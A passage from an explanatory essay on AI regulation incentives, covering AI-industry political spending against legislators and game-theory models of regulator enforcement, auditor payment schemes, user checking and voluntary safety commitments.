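But other legislators kept speaking out. Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month. In September, potential Democratic candidates were competing to respond to the risks of AI, according to Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026). Bores was also still campaigning on the subject, and told Gioino (2026) in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". In October, twenty House Democrats publicly pressed OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

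The punishment was also less clear than in the model. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's loss wasn't evidence that voters reject candidates with such views. An ambitious legislator might conclude that supporting AI safety is popular but writing the bill is politically dangerous.

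Leading the Future looked little more frightening after the November elections than before. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan reports that the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million, and that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, much of the network's general election spending went to candidates in safe seats. That can't have changed many results, but it may have made the winners more willing to listen to the network.

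The network's budget limits how many people it can punish. At $8.1 million per target, $100 million pays for about 12 campaigns. Suppose a legislator loses ten times as much from being a target as she gains from sponsoring a successful bill. By the formula for safety in numbers, sponsoring becomes worthwhile once more than 120 legislators do it, and 120 is less than a quarter of Congress. Campaigns for state legislatures are usually much cheaper, so the same money could threaten many more state legislators. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that AI committees on both sides spent money in state elections too.

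None of this shows how many legislators quietly dropped a bill. People considering a run for higher office want attention, so their behavior is poor evidence of how a little-known state representative would act. Congress has still not passed binding safeguards, but that might be because of party divisions rather than fear of the network. A better test would compare how many AI bills legislators sponsor in 2027 with how many they sponsored in 2025, separately for those in safe seats and those who could lose a primary. Making the same comparison for bills on other technology issues would show whether any change was specific to AI.

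The rescue of Bores also has a drawback. Legislators who need Anthropic's money to survive an attack by OpenAI's allies may hesitate to regulate Anthropic, and few legislators can count on getting $15 million.

### Why a regulator may stop enforcing

Regulators who have nothing to fear may still neglect their work. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) examine this in *Trust AI Regulation?* using *evolutionary game theory*, in which people copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best choice. Their model has three populations. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules.

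In one example, a developer saves 0.5 by skipping safety work, and a fine costs it 1.5. A regulator receives 4 in funding whenever a user adopts the system. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing a violator costs another 0.5.

| Regulator's choice | Regulator's payoff if the developer complies | Regulator's payoff if the developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | 3.5 | 3 |
| Don't enforce | 4 | 4 |

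Regulators who don't enforce always do better, so the others copy them until enforcement disappears. A heavier fine makes no difference, because nobody imposes it. Developers then stop making their systems safe. Users keep adopting these systems if unsafe AI is still better than none, and abandon them if it is harmful.

One remedy is to reward regulators for each violator they catch. With a reward of 2, enforcing against a violator is worth 5 to the regulator, so enforcement is worthwhile if at least a third of developers are violating. Developers comply only if at least a third of regulators are enforcing. This can produce an endless cycle in which widespread violations lead regulators to enforce, enforcement makes developers comply, and regulators then stop enforcing because there are no violators left to catch.

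The other remedy is for users to adopt a system only if its regulator has a good record. Enforcement can then last, because a lax regulator loses all its funding and gets 0, while one that enforces gets 3.5 even when every developer complies. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the regulator loses money by doing its job, and the users' caution mostly keeps them from adopting AI.

The model fits private auditors better than public agencies. The Commission's budget doesn't depend on how many people use ChatGPT, and few users know anything about a regulator's record. Large customers could learn it, though. When Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028, a bank or a university could refuse to buy an AI model unless its auditor had a good record. For this to work, somebody would have to publish which auditor examined which AI model and what each auditor had missed.

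### Paying auditors to stay alert

*Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways a government could pay private auditors. A bounty pays an auditor only when she catches unsafe behaviour. A *vigilant incentive* pays her unless she fails to detect unsafe behaviour. The paper finds that vigilant incentives can sustain a healthy market for auditing, while bounties destabilise it.

To see why, suppose an auditor performs 100 audits, and five of the audited developers have committed a violation. Careful testing costs her 1 per audit and finds every violation. Careless testing costs nothing and finds none.

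| Payment | Careful auditor's profit | Careless auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each violation caught | −50 | 0 |
| 30 for each violation caught | 50 | 0 |
| 10 for each audit, unless she missed a violation | 900 | 950 |
| 30 for each audit, unless she missed a violation | 2,900 | 2,850 |

A bounty of 10 drives careful auditors out of business. A bounty of 30 keeps them in business for now, but if their work deters most violations, they will catch too few to cover their costs. The vigilant incentive pays them even if every developer complies.

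But it doesn't guarantee careful work. Under both schemes, the careless auditor does better when the payment is 10, and the careful one does better when it is 30. The payment has to exceed the cost of careful testing divided by the share of audits that involve a violation. That threshold is 20 here, and it would be 100 if only one developer in 100 violated. The government could avoid such high payments by planting faults in some of the models it gives auditors. If one audit in five contained a planted fault, a payment slightly above 5 would be enough. The government would also know when an auditor had missed a planted fault, so it could withhold payment without having to discover the miss by other means.

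### When both penalties and checking are needed

Users can also do their own checks on developers, for example by reading an audit before renewing a contract. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often and study repeated interactions between users and developers. They find that AI is both safe and widely used only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally.

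Suppose a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs it 1, and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.5. A user who never checks stays for all ten rounds whatever the developer does, while one who checks leaves after one round if the AI is unsafe.

| Developer's choice | Average profit per round from a user who never checks | Average profit per round from a user who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 |
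| Unsafe | 3.5 | 0.35 |

If at least 16% of users check, the developer does better by making its system safe. But once all developers are safe, checking is wasted effort, and users copy those who don't check. When fewer than 16% still check, the developer does better with an unsafe system again. Raising the penalty to 1.5 reduces the unsafe developer's profit from a trusting user to 2.5, so the developer does better with a safe system even if nobody checks.

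Checking is still necessary if AI starts out unsafe and people refuse to use it. A developer that invests in safety then gains nothing, because it has no customers. Users risk little if they try a system, check it and leave quickly when it is unsafe, and by doing this they give the first safe developer a market.

State fines of $1 million are probably too small to meet the first condition, since a few days' delay to a major release can cost a developer more than that. An EU fine could meet it. On the second condition, users can't test a frontier model themselves, so checking will be easy only if auditors publish findings that an ordinary customer can understand.

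### Penalties for broken promises

A penalty can also prohibit too much. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a race in which a developer that skips precautions moves faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If skipping them makes it 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster:

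- Below 33%, the developers are better off on average if they take the risk.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if all were careful, but competition pushes them to take the risk.
- Above 78%, they are careful without any regulation.

A sanction helps only when the chance of disaster is in the middle range, and a regulator may not know that chance in advance. Han and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers choose whether to commit to safety and punishing only those who break their commitment. In their model of a short race, this improves safety in the middle range without blocking useful risks in the lowest range.

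That conclusion comes from a model in which a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed the public, society would want caution at much lower levels of risk, and a voluntary scheme would let a reckless developer decline to commit. California and New York reduce this problem by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI under SB 53 relied on that requirement. But a developer can still protect itself by promising very little in its framework.

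### Getting stuck with the wrong standard

Even a standard that works can be hard to replace. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community choosing between two AI agents. One tries to please its user, while the other weighs the harm each request might do and sometimes refuses. Users can tell afterwards when a request has gone badly, and they talk to one another about it.

When conditions favour the harm-weighing agent, it almost always takes over once its adoption passes a critical level. Below that level, the community drifts back to the agent that pleases. But the community has limited resources, and if its effective size is too large, it may run out of them before the harm-weighing agent takes over. Effective size is the number of people who form independent judgements, so a million users who all repeat the same few stories count as a small community.

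Once the harm-weighing agent has taken over, the community can't go back. That is good if the agent's idea of harm matches the community's, but otherwise the community is stuck with the mismatch. The agent may also miss harms that appear only years later. The model has no regulator, but legislators who write an audit standard into law face a similar risk, because the standard will be hard to change once developers and auditors have built their businesses around it. An expiry date would force a later legislature to review the standard.

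### When public bodies want different things

Public bodies can also work against one another. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to Anthropic's models, while QuitGPT's organisers boycotted OpenAI partly to get restrictions on military use. A developer facing opposing demands like these may lose something whichever side it satisfies.

The effect on the quorum can be large. Suppose that, in the $100 million example, a government department will also cancel a $200 million contract if the developer keeps its safety tests. Skipping the tests is then worth $300 million to the developer, and the quorum rises from ten to 30, even though the department has not retaliated against any monitors.

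Two regulators with conflicting demands can likewise deter less than one. Suppose the developer gains $100 million by skipping the tests. If one regulator would impose an expected loss of $150 million for skipping them, the developer runs them. If a second regulator would also impose an expected loss of $120 million for the delay the tests cause, the expected loss from skipping them is only $30 million more than from running them, so the developer skips them. Regulators who can't agree on everything could still agree on a few violations that none of them will excuse.

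Leading the Future's proposal for a single national set of rules would remove conflicts between states. It could also remove some of the states' power to act when federal officials do nothing, and a developer would then have fewer authorities to win over.

Authorities that do agree may still leave the work to the strongest one. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) studies a great power and its partners who try to deter an attack together. Making war more rewarding for the great power strengthens deterrence but also leads its partners to free ride. A larger coalition can deter better or worse, depending on how dominant the great power is. If AI regulators behaved the same way, smaller authorities might do less as the Commission became more active. American attorneys general have a reason to stay active, since the Commission's fines go to the EU and a state collects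 penalties only if it brings a case itself.
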